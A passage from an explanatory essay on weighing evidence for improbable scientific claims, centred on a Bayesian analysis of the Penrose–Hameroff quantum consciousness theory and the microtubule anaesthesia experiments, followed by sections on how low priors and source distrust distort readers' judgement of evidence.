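| Also a design checked by opponents | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.35% | 286 |

Preregistration helps a great deal at first because it deals with flexible analysis, but it doesn't prevent equipment faults or forged score sheets. The biggest remaining risk in the example is then a flawed procedure, so having an outside party hold the data improves the limit only slightly until someone fixes the procedure too.

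Having someone other than the experimenter keep a record of the data works best if it begins as soon as the data exist. In the 1970s, colleagues of the parapsychologist Walter Levy became suspicious of his rat experiments and secretly connected a second recorder to the computer. Their record showed only chance results, while Levy's official one showed an effect, and he admitted faking the data. The Transparent Psi Project did this openly, sending its results to an outside database as they came in.

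Opponents who run an experiment together can also expose flaws that neither would find alone. Alexander describes a study by Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psychic abilities, and Richard Wiseman, who did not. They tested whether people's skin reacts when someone stares at them over a video link. Both used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, but only Schlitz's sessions showed an effect. A later joint study found no such difference, so the first may have been a fluke. If Schlitz had worked alone, readers would have seen only the positive result. Collaboration is also a better safeguard than a researcher's reputation for scepticism, since Soal had that reputation too.

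Researchers can also let doubters check a claim themselves. Jaynes recalls that when he and a student greatly improved a method for analysing signals, other scientists at first suspected they were charlatans. The two gave away their software so that anyone could try it on their own data, and the method found acceptance.

A single laboratory is unlikely to get ε below one in a million by such means. Three laboratories with a 1% risk each could together reach that level if their errors were independent. For memory transfer by RNA, making the errors independent would mean using different species, kinds of training and ways of extracting the RNA, with at least one experiment in which the donors learned something without being shocked.

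## A worked case: microtubules, anaesthesia and quantum consciousness

In the 1990s, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed orchestrated objective reduction, the best-known quantum theory of consciousness. Researchers have since tested it in both physics and anaesthesiology. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on eight rats. They took longer to lose consciousness after receiving a drug that binds to microtubules, as the theory had predicted. Michael Wiest, who worked on the study, now argues that experiments support the theory.

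### The theory as a chain of claims

Microtubules are tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of many copies of a protein called tubulin. They help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for moving material within cells. Penrose and Hameroff propose that microtubules can enter superpositions, in which a quantum system combines several states at once, and that consciousness arises when these superpositions collapse into a single state.

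The theory requires at least four claims to be true:

1. Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on microtubules.
2. Microtubules in living neurons hold quantum states that last long enough and spread widely enough to affect what the brain does.
3. Gravity makes those states collapse.
4. The collapses are moments of conscious experience.

An experiment can support one of these claims and leave the others as doubtful as before. For example, anaesthetics could work by acting on microtubules through ordinary chemistry, without any long-lasting quantum states.

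The claim about gravity comes with a formula for how long a superposition lasts:

t = ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass in the superposition. More displaced mass means a larger E and a faster collapse. Penrose and Hameroff originally set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) reports their calculation that about 20 billion tubulins, spread over some 20,000 neurons, would have to be in superposition together.

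Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, list several "dubitable points" that supporters must establish. The quantum state has to exist at body temperature, span many neurons, and both respond to and influence their electrical activity. Wiest and Puniani think experiments now support all these points. They say that if physicists rule out Penrose's account of collapse, another could replace it. That would preserve the general idea, but a theory without gravitational collapse is a different hypothesis and needs its own prior.

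The last claim is the hardest to test. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, point out that the theory has no rule for matching particular collapses to particular experiences, such as the redness of red. Even fully confirming that collapses occur in microtubules would not show which experience each one corresponds to.

### Quantum states in a warm brain

A superposition tends to break down when a system interacts with its surroundings, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence would destroy superpositions in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Supporters of the theory replied that he had assumed the superposed states were tens of nanometres apart, whereas the theory separates them by about the width of an atomic nucleus. Khan and colleagues cite a corrected estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Wiest also objects that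 Tegmark treated the brain as a system in thermal equilibrium, although living tissue is not in equilibrium.

The correction is fair, but even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times shorter than the original theory's 25 milliseconds. Since 2014 Penrose and Hameroff have also considered much faster collapses, lasting about 10⁻⁷ seconds. By their formula a shorter time requires more mass, and Ma and Wang estimate the requirement at about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one ten-thousandth of those in the brain. Visual scenes and brain waves change far more slowly than this, so Penrose and Hameroff suggest that slightly different microtubule frequencies interfere to produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

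This change makes the theory easier to reconcile with decoherence but weakens some of its earlier support. The original collapse time matched a known brain rhythm because Penrose and Hameroff chose it to match. If the time can range from 10⁻⁷ seconds to half a second, finding a brain rhythm in that range is hardly evidence for the theory.

### The underground search for radiation

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi independently found the same formula for the collapse time. He also supplied equations for how the collapse unfolds, which Penrose has not done. In Diósi's equations, collapse constantly jostles charged particles, so all ordinary matter should give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under 1,400 metres of rock at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory.

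The amount of radiation depends on a length called R₀, over which the model smears out the mass of each particle. Some smearing is necessary because the formula would otherwise make every superposition collapse instantly. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give the expected number of extra events in the detector:

expected events = (1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³) / R₀³

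Penrose had suggested setting R₀ to the natural spread in the position of an atomic nucleus, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for the germanium in the detector. The formula then predicts about 144,000 extra events. In about 62 days of data, the detector recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, and the physicists expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity alone. Diósi's equations with that value of R₀ are therefore wrong. The experiment showed that R₀ is at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, and the XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

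A larger R₀ also slows collapse, which is a problem for the theory of consciousness. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports that, under the Gran Sasso limit, about 10²³ tubulins would have to act together to collapse within 25 milliseconds if the superposed states are only a nucleus's width apart. The whole brain contains about 10²⁰. If whole proteins are displaced instead, 10¹² tubulins would be enough, but the brain would have to keep a far larger mass in superposition than physicists have managed in comparable laboratory experiments.

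McQueen accepts that the experiment refutes this version of the theory, but says nobody had advocated it. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous and works retroactively, so a particle was never spread out enough to receive a large jolt, and his version predicts no such radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, agree that the experiment did not test Penrose's collapse time on its own.

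The result should still lower the theory's probability, because it rules out some versions of it. If a reader had given the theory a prior of 1 in 1,000, with a third of that for versions that use Diósi's equations and a small R₀, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,500. The rest survives partly because Penrose's account is incomplete. It has no equations for the collapse, so a radiation test can neither refute nor support it. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts, since the existing equations have led to problems. Curceanu and colleagues are less patient with alternatives and say nobody should use them as "an unspecified escape from one result".

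### What consciousness researchers think

In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) asked 166 consciousness researchers to rate ten types of theory. All had attended the 2018 or 2019 conference of the field's main scientific association. Only 14.3% considered quantum theories promising, and 53.9% considered them not promising. By comparison, 58.0% considered global workspace theory promising. That theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available across its systems.

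About as few respondents, 14.4%, called one other theory promising, but many were neutral about it, perhaps because they did not know it well. Quantum theories stood out because so many respondents rejected them, and by that measure they count as fringe.

However, *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of 68 articles covering 29 theories, found that quantum theories were among those with the most articles. The two findings are compatible because a few committed researchers can produce many papers.

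Like the survey of neuroscientists about memory, this one doesn't provide a prior, because respondents didn't estimate probabilities. It also grouped all quantum theories together and didn't define "promising". About 39% of the respondents were graduate students, and few are likely to have checked the physics themselves. The calculations below use an illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000.

### Eight rats and 69 seconds

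Khan and colleagues tested whether the anaesthetic gas isoflurane acts on microtubules. They used epothilone B, a cancer drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. Unlike many such drugs, it readily enters the brain, and in earlier work it stayed there for at least 16 days.

In each session, the researchers put a rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and periodically turned it on its back. They treated it as unconscious once it could not get all four paws back on the floor within 30 seconds. This is the field's standard test, called loss of the righting reflex. Each of the eight male rats had several sessions with injections of an inactive solution, then received epothilone B, then had more sessions. The researchers gave injections after the measurement so that the stress would not affect that day's result.

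The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after epothilone B (p = 0.0016). Seven of the eight took longer. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large, although small experiments tend to exaggerate effects. The people who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

#### The order of the sessions

Every rat was tested first without the drug and then with it, so anything else that changed over those weeks could have caused the difference. The obvious candidate is tolerance, since animals that breathe an anaesthetic repeatedly may become harder to put to sleep. Keeping the researchers unaware of the injections does not prevent this.

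Khan and colleagues tried to estimate how much tolerance had contributed. Before the drug, the rats had been losing the reflex slightly faster over time, by 1.3 seconds per day. But those sessions were about three days apart, and the later ones were only two days apart, which might produce more tolerance. The researchers therefore picked out pairs of early sessions that were two days apart. Between these, the time to lose the reflex rose by an average of 2.5 seconds per day, or 40 seconds over 16 days. They concluded that tolerance could not plausibly explain all 69 seconds.

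If this estimate is right, the drug accounts for 29 seconds, less than half of the reported effect. But Khan and colleagues stress that the rise of 2.5 seconds per day did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.7), so there may have been no tolerance at all. Tolerance could also explain the entire 69 seconds, which would take a rise of only 4.3 seconds per day. A p-value of 0.7 from 20 pairs implies a standard error of roughly 6 seconds per day, so a rise of that size is well within the margin of error.

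Results from four other rats, which never received epothilone B, were mixed. Over about 70 days of sessions they too slowed down by 69 seconds, so tolerance can produce an effect as large as the one attributed to the drug. But the researchers followed the treated rats for a much shorter time, at most 22 days after the drug. In pairs of sessions two days apart before a 41-day break, the untreated rats seemed to get faster. After the break, they slowed by 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injection. The untreated rats were also older and more than twice as heavy as the others had been at the start.

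A better design would have given half the rats epothilone B and the other half only the inactive solution, on the same schedule, so that tolerance affected both groups equally. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think the drug probably had some effect, but not to trust the figure of 69 seconds.

### A related drug with the opposite effect

A year later, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) tested three cancer drugs that act on microtubules, along with morphine. Unlike the rat experiment, the study compared separate groups of treated and untreated animals. The researchers raised the isoflurane concentration in steps to find the EC50, the concentration at which half of the mice lost the righting reflex. A lower EC50 means greater sensitivity to the gas.

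| Drug | Action on microtubules | EC50 with drug | EC50 with saline | Mice became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% | More sensitive |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% | Slightly less sensitive |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 0.74% | 0.98% | More sensitive |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% | 0.97% | Less sensitive |

Each group contained 11 or 12 mice. Ma and Wang say the theory predicts that stabilising microtubules protects animals from anaesthesia. Paclitaxel and vinblastine changed sensitivity in the directions that this predicts, but epothilone D changed it in the opposite direction. The epothilone D result should count for more than the other two because the drug is the closest relative of the one in the rat experiment and the only one of the three cancer drugs that enters the brain easily.

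The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The mice received 2 milligrams of epothilone D per kilogram every day for two weeks, or 28 milligrams per kilogram in total, while most of the rats received a single dose of 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B per kilogram. A drug can easily have one effect at a low dose and another when it builds up. Mice and rats may also respond differently, and the measurements differed. In a test closer to the rat experiment, Li and colleagues timed how long the mice took to lose the reflex at a fixed 1.2% isoflurane. Mice on epothilone D tended to lose it sooner, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

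The mouse experiment had its own flaws. The researchers dissolved epothilone D in ethanol before diluting it, but gave the comparison group only saline, and they acknowledge that a better control was possible. The drug also changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the blood, which suggests it might have affected breathing. A change in breathing alters how quickly an animal takes in an anaesthetic gas, regardless of what the gas does to its microtubules.

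#### Support from either direction

Li and colleagues nevertheless say their results support microtubules as a target of anaesthetics. Other researchers have been more enthusiastic. Wiest and Puniani write that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say the study "broadly replicated" the rat result.

The weaker of these claims is defensible. If three drugs that bind to microtubules all change an animal's sensitivity to isoflurane, that is some evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, whichever way the changes go. But it is misleading to call this a replication, because one epothilone made rats harder to anaesthetise and a different one made mice easier to anaesthetise. The inference is also weak, because morphine changed sensitivity nearly as much as epothilone D did, yet it works mainly through opioid receptors.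 Li and colleagues accept that several mechanisms could explain morphine's effect.

No laboratory appears to have published a direct repeat of the epothilone B experiment. Studies of people provide limited evidence. In one, patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers during breast cancer surgery than other patients, and their blood pressure rose more at the first incision. But their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly. Ma and Wang call for preregistered experiments with adequate statistical power in independent laboratories.

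### From the rats to the theory

The p-value of 0.0016 in the rat experiment corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 36. That figure applies only to the claim that the rats' times really changed, which would be true even if tolerance were the whole cause. To judge how much the experiment should change belief in the Penrose–Hameroff theory, a reader has to estimate how probable the result is if the theory is true and if it is false.

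The following inputs are illustrative:

- If the theory is true, microtubules are certainly a target of anaesthetics.
- If the theory is false, there is still a 20% chance that they are a target.
- If they are a target, there is a 60% chance of a result like the one in the rats.
- If they are not a target, there is a 15% chance of such a result, through tolerance, luck or some other effect of the drug.

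The probability of the result if the theory is false is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 0.24. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.24 = 2.5, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 400.

| Hypothesis | Before the experiment | Probability of the result | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Penrose–Hameroff theory is true | 0.1% | 60% | 0.25% |
| Microtubules are a target, but the theory is false | 20% | 60% | 50% |
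| Microtubules are not a target | 80% | 15% | 50% |

The experiment was designed to test whether microtubules are a target of anaesthetics, and it raises the probability that they are from about one in five to one in two. But almost all of this increase goes to the possibility that they are a target for some reason unrelated to the theory. That possibility was 200 times as probable as the theory before the experiment and still is, because both predict the result equally well.

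Testing more rats would not solve this problem. Suppose later experiments proved that microtubules are a target. The theory predicts this with certainty, but there was a 20% chance of it being true even if the theory were false, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.2 = 5. The theory's probability would rise to about 1 in 200, and further confirmations of the finding by other laboratories would not raise it any higher.

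#### Changing the inputs

Readers may disagree with any of these numbers. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the prior at 1 in 1,000.

| Changed input | Likelihood ratio from the rats | Posterior after the rats | Likelihood ratio from proof of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1 in 400 | 5 |
| Target 50% likely without the theory | 1.6 | 1 in 625 | 2 |
| Target 5% likely without the theory | 3.5 | 1 in 290 | 20 |
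| Target 1% likely without the theory | 3.9 | 1 in 260 | 100 |
| Result 30% likely without a target | 1.7 | 1 in 600 | 5 |
| Result 5% likely without a target | 3.8 | 1 in 270 | 5 |

In these examples, the rat experiment multiplies the odds by at most 4. The 30% row is worth taking seriously because, given the order of the sessions, tolerance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference.

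The most important number for interpreting future experiments is the probability that anaesthetics would act on microtubules even if the quantum theory were false. If that probability is 1%, proof that they do act on microtubules would raise the theory's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11. But 1% seems too low. Researchers proposed microtubules as a target in 1968, decades before Penrose and Hameroff published their theory, and later experiments showed that anaesthetic gases bind to them. A scientist with no interest in quantum physics could therefore have thought the idea had a reasonable chance of being true.

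We can add the mouse experiment to the same calculation. Suppose that if microtubules are a target, a stabilising drug has a 60% chance of making animals less sensitive and a 15% chance of making them more sensitive, and that if they aren't, each outcome has a 15% chance. The epothilone D result is then equally probable whether or not microtubules are a target, so the combined likelihood ratio for the theory stays at 2.5. If we instead agree with Li and colleagues that a change in either direction is a sign of a target, we might give each direction a 37.5% chance. Both experiments then support the theory slightly, with a combined ratio of about 3, but the ratio for the rats alone drops from 2.5 to 1.9. Supporters can't treat the rat result as a specific prediction that came true and also count the opposite result in mice as confirmation.

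### Is there really no classical explanation?

Supporters could object that the calculation is too generous to ordinary explanations. Wellesley College's announcement of the rat experiment, *Wellesley team's new research on anesthesia unlocks important clues*, argues that there is no known classical way for anaesthetics to cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. "Classical" here means without the kind of quantum states the theory requires. Wiest (2025) gives the argument in more detail in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*.

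According to Wiest, the most natural classical explanation is that anaesthetics disrupt the transport of materials along microtubules. Synapses would then run short of the proteins and chemicals they need, neurons would communicate less, and the animal would lose consciousness. Isoflurane does weaken synapses, but studies have traced this effect to the protein syntaxin 1A and to mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Wiest concludes that current evidence does not support the transport explanation.

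That is a reason to lower the probability of one classical explanation, but his own team did not rule it out. Khan and colleagues describe the same chain of events as conceivable and call their results "potentially consistent with classical models of consciousness". They also note that a change in microtubules could affect syntaxin 1A, which would make the two findings compatible.

Other explanations don't require isoflurane to act on microtubules. The experiment changed the rats' microtubules with a drug and measured their response to the gas. A stabilising drug that stays in the brain for two weeks could change how neurons move receptors to their surfaces, or how strongly they respond to signals. The gas might then work less well on its usual targets. Wiest acknowledges that mice whose receptors for the signalling chemical GABA do not function are somewhat resistant to isoflurane, so a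 drug that altered those receptors might have a similar effect.

Someone who fully accepts Wiest's argument might assign a 1% chance, instead of 20%, to microtubules being an anaesthetic target if the theory is false. According to the table, this would raise the rat experiment's likelihood ratio only from 2.5 to 3.9. With the other inputs unchanged, the ratio can't exceed 4, because the result could still have come from tolerance or another effect of the drug.

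The argument also depends on the assumption that a missing classical explanation favours the quantum one, but nobody has shown how a stabilising drug would protect a superposition from isoflurane in a living rat. The formula for collapse time doesn't cover epothilone B, so the prediction that stabilisers delay anaesthesia depends on auxiliary assumptions about what the drug does to vibrations inside tubulin and how those vibrations respond to the gas. If another stabiliser has the opposite effect, supporters can revise these assumptions and keep the theory. That is legitimate, but it means that some of the credit for a successful prediction belongs to the assumptions.

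#### The argument for a single target

Wiest also argues for microtubules from the general behaviour of anaesthetic gases. The gases differ greatly chemically, but their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil. Half a dose of one plus half a dose of another works about as well as a full dose of either, even when the two affect a particular ion channel very differently. Effective doses are also similar across species. Wiest thinks this suggests a single main target, and cites a computer model in which binding to tubulin predicted the strength of several anaesthetics.

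These patterns need explaining, and they may favour microtubules over some other candidates. But the gases dissolve in greasy pockets in many proteins, so the link with olive oil does not identify one protein. An argument for microtubules as the main target also establishes only the first claim in the chain. In the calculation above, even certainty about that claim made the whole theory only 5 times as likely.

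#### Bold predictions

Khan and colleagues argue, more modestly, that most classical theories of consciousness don't predict which molecules anaesthetics act on, whereas theories based on microtubules do. The experiment was therefore a harder test for the microtubule theories, and they passed it.

Passing a test that a theory could have failed is evidence for the theory, but the strength of that evidence depends on how probable the result would be if the theory were false. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a related mistake in the 2007 essay *My Wild and Reckless Youth*. When he was young, he believed that neurons exploit quantum gravity, as Penrose had suggested. He felt entitled to the belief because it made a testable prediction, that neuroscientists would one day find quantum coherence in neurons. He later realised that an untested prediction gave him no reason to believe the theory,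 which explained the existing evidence no better than "I don't know".

### Energy transfer in isolated microtubules

The experiments closest to Yudkowsky's old prediction concern microtubules outside the brain. The tubulin in microtubules contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. Ma and Wang describe a 2023 study in which researchers excited tryptophan in microtubules and measured how far the energy travelled before it was lost. It moved about 6.6 nanometres and persisted for about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is difficult to explain if the energy hops at random from one molecule to the next. Adding either of two anaesthetics, isoflurane or etomidate, shortened the distance.

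In 2024 another team reported superradiance in large assemblies of microtubules at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules emit light together and more strongly than they would separately. The effect grew with the size of the structures, although one might expect larger structures to lose their quantum properties more easily.

Unlike the rat experiment, these studies bear on the claim that microtubules hold quantum states. They make it harder to argue that a warm protein structure can't show any collective quantum effect, but the effects still fall far short of what the theory needs. A distance of 6.6 nanometres is about a quarter of the width of one microtubule, and the theory needs a state that spans thousands of neurons. A time of 10⁻⁸ seconds is a tenth of the fast collapse time and 2.5 million times shorter than the original 25 milliseconds. The researchers also used light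 to excite the microtubules, which were in laboratory preparations.

Researchers have reported quantum effects in the way that plants transfer energy during photosynthesis, but few people conclude from this that plants are conscious. Quantum effects in a biological molecule may help it do its job, or may have no function at all.

The anaesthetic result is more specific, because supporters had predicted that anaesthetics would dampen quantum effects in microtubules. However, a molecule that lodges in a protein might easily disturb the movement of energy nearby. Suppose the result had a 90% chance if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the 2.5 from the rats would raise the theory's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 130. Even that is too high, because the two results are not independent if the theory is false. Both become more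 likely if anaesthetics affect tubulin in some ordinary way.

Supporters also cite studies of living neurons and people. A group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay reported that vibrations in the microtubules of cultured neurons influence when those neurons fire. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported MRI signals in the brains of awake people that they interpret as signs of quantum entanglement. Warren argued that ordinary pulsation and blood flow might produce such signals. Ma and Wang say that nobody has published an independent replication of the MRI result. They add that other laboratories still need to establish whether the microtubule vibrations are reproducible and meet the theory's quantum requirements.

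A more informative experiment would measure a quantum signal from microtubules in living animals as they go under anaesthesia. Ma and Wang suggest testing several anaesthetics at different doses to see whether each one weakens the signal in proportion to its power to cause unconsciousness. An ordinary chemical role for microtubules would not obviously produce that pattern, so finding it could favour the quantum theory over the classical alternatives. The rat experiment could not distinguish between them because both predicted the same 69-second delay.

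## When a low prior distorts the reading of evidence

The order of the sessions in the epothilone experiment was a weakness, and it would have been one even if the rats had lost consciousness sooner instead of later. A reader who thinks quantum consciousness is absurd might judge the whole experiment poor because of its conclusion. If that reader then applies a low prior, the theory's implausibility is counted twice.

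### Counting the prior twice

Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and an experiment supports it with a likelihood ratio of 10. The posterior probability should be about 1 in 100. A reader who assumes the experiment was sloppy only because the theory is improbable, and so cuts the ratio to 2, gets about 1 in 500. This counts the theory's improbability twice, because the prior already accounts for it.

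After one experiment this hardly matters, because either way the theory is almost certainly false. The error grows as independent results accumulate.

| Positive results | Posterior with a ratio of 10 each | Posterior with each ratio cut to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 3% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 51% |

Readers often have good reasons to lower a likelihood ratio. A small sample or a missing control group weakens an experiment whatever it found. Jaynes's allowance for deception is also legitimate, because it concerns how easily the result could arise if the theory were false, which doesn't depend on how improbable the theory is.

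MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, agrees that different priors don't justify disagreeing about how strong the data are, but adds that people can reasonably set different standards of proof. In a simple version, one should accept a claim only if its probability exceeds:

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Someone who considers accepting a false theory nine times as bad as rejecting a true one would accept a theory only if its probability were above 90%. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad would accept it at anything over 50%. At a posterior of 80%, these two people would make different decisions even though they agree about the evidence.

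### When a surprising report should lower trust

A surprising claim can still be a good reason to doubt whoever makes it. In *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), Scott Alexander gives an example much like Novella's deer and Bigfoot. He would believe a friend in Berkeley who said she had seen a coyote near her house, but if she said she had seen a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. This looks like confirmation bias, and Alexander increasingly doubts that anyone can separate it from normal reasoning.

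A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann helps to separate them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that it allows only two kinds of source. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, saying yes with probability *a*. If *h* is the prior probability of the hypothesis and *r* is the prior probability that the source is reliable, then after a positive report:

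P(hypothesis true) = h × (r + (1 − r) × a) / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

P(source reliable) = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

The table shows what happens when *r* is 80% and *a* is 50%.

| Prior for the hypothesis | Hypothesis after the report | Trust in the source after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The likelihood ratio is 9 in every row because it depends only on *r* and *a*. A low prior greatly reduces trust in the source, since a reliable source would rarely report something so improbable. But the report still makes the hypothesis about nine times as likely. It would be a mistake to judge the same report again using the reduced trust. With trust at 0.8%, the ratio would be only 1.02, and the report would seem worthless.

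Real sources are rarely either perfect or random, but people seem to reason somewhat as the Bovens–Hartmann model describes. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants judged a source's reliability after it reported something unlikely, and their judgements supported the model.

Distrust of a report can also weaken its evidence, regardless of the theory's prior. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a reader who isn't sure that a source has described its evidence accurately. Suppose a paper implies that its result had a 50% chance if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that this description is wrong, in which case the result had a 50% chance either way. For this reader, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 5. If the stated chances were 5% and 0.5%, the stated ratio would still be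 10, but the reader's would be only 1.7. Readers have reason to doubt a paper's description of its evidence if that description makes the result very unlikely whether or not the theory is true.

People appear to respond to how rare a signal is, even when its rarity doesn't favor either hypothesis. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer under both hypotheses changed people's average conclusions. In another experiment, by Hu, 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the information they received about the evidence.

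### Judging sources by whether they agree

Unlike the two-type model, a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson can represent a source that is usually wrong, because it lets the probability that a source is right range from 0 to 1. The reader starts with an average estimate of that probability, called trust, and revises it after each report. Trust rises if the report agrees with what the reader already believes and falls if it doesn't.

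Using the new level of trust to judge the next report on the same question distorts a reader's view of the evidence. The table shows this for a reader who starts with 67% trust in a laboratory and gives a theory a prior of 1 in 1,000, as the laboratory reports one positive result after another.

| Positive reports | Trust before the latest report | Theory, updating step by step | Theory, considering all reports together |
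|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 330 |
| 3 | 40% | 1 in 750 | 1 in 250 |
| 4 | 33% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 200 |

By the third report, the reader thinks the laboratory is more often wrong than right and treats its positive results as evidence against the theory. After the fourth, the theory seems less likely than it did at the start. Across these reports, the reader double counts the theory's low prior, first using it as a reason to distrust the laboratory and then using that distrust as a reason to keep doubting the theory.

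The last column shows the correct calculation, which accounts for the fact that if the theory is true, the laboratory has been right all along. Merdes and colleagues point out that people reasoning this way would have to remember every past report and recalculate from their original priors each time, which seems unrealistic.

#### How whole groups go wrong

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents who updated step by step in this way. Every agent started out 50% confident in a single claim. Over 50 rounds, they occasionally received evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and agents who became confident could tell their neighbours what they believed. For comparison, other agents kept their trust fixed at 66%, and each communicating agent had a counterpart that saw the same direct evidence but never talked to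 anyone.

A group counted as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that it was false. Agents with fixed trust who didn't communicate never polarised. Judging sources by agreement caused some polarisation even without communication, and communication made it worse. The combined effect was larger in bigger groups, and weaker evidence also increased polarisation. Agents who adjusted their trust were about as accurate overall as those who didn't.

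These agents started out undecided, but people usually come to a fringe theory with a strong opinion. Merdes and colleagues found in their own simulations that agents with extreme priors virtually ignored the data.

Scientists can stay divided even if none of them counts an opponent's results as evidence for the opposite conclusion. In the model from *Scientific Polarization* (2017), ignoring colleagues with very different beliefs is enough, provided that trust falls quickly as beliefs diverge. If scientists always give their opponents' evidence some weight, the split eventually closes, although this can take a very long time.

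Hahn and colleagues describe a safer way to judge a source by comparing its past reports with outcomes that are now known. For the sea slug experiment, a reader could check how often the laboratory's less controversial findings have replicated. That record would provide some evidence of the laboratory's reliability that doesn't depend on the reader's view of the RNA claim.

### Scientists judging identical methods

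Researchers can test whether conclusions affect judgements of quality by showing people the same methods with different results. MacCoun describes a 1977 experiment by Mahoney, who asked experts in behaviour modification to review a manuscript about whether rewards weaken motivation. The experts rated the same methods more favourably when the results supported their own approach. The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake, which the experts were significantly more likely to notice if they disliked the results.

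A reader can make only valid criticisms and still be biased. Suppose ten studies support a theory and ten count against it. Each supporting study multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 3, and each opposing study divides them by 3, so together they leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose half the studies on each side contain a serious mistake, but a sceptic checks only the supporting studies and correctly discards the five flawed ones. The remaining studies reduce the odds by a factor of 243.

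Jonathan Koehler studied the same problem in 1993. In the first of two experiments, he gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. The participants gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong.

The second experiment involved scientists on opposite sides of the debate over ESP. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Those who replied evaluated an invented telepathy experiment with either good or bad methods and either positive or negative results. The good and bad versions differed in details such as how the experimenters randomised the trials and kept the sender apart from the receiver. Respondents answered nine questions on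 a seven-point scale and wrote comments.

Both groups gave better ratings to experiments that agreed with them. MacCoun notes that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). Only about 39 sceptics replied, roughly ten for each version of the experiment. A p-value of 0.10 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 1.6 by the Sellke formula. In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the good experiment less than the bad one, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

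Some of this bias may have been reasonable. A sceptic who reads about a successful telepathy experiment should more strongly suspect flaws that the report doesn't mention. But the positive result doesn't make the procedures described in the report any worse. An overall quality rating can't separate these two judgements.

### Readers who start with the wrong prior

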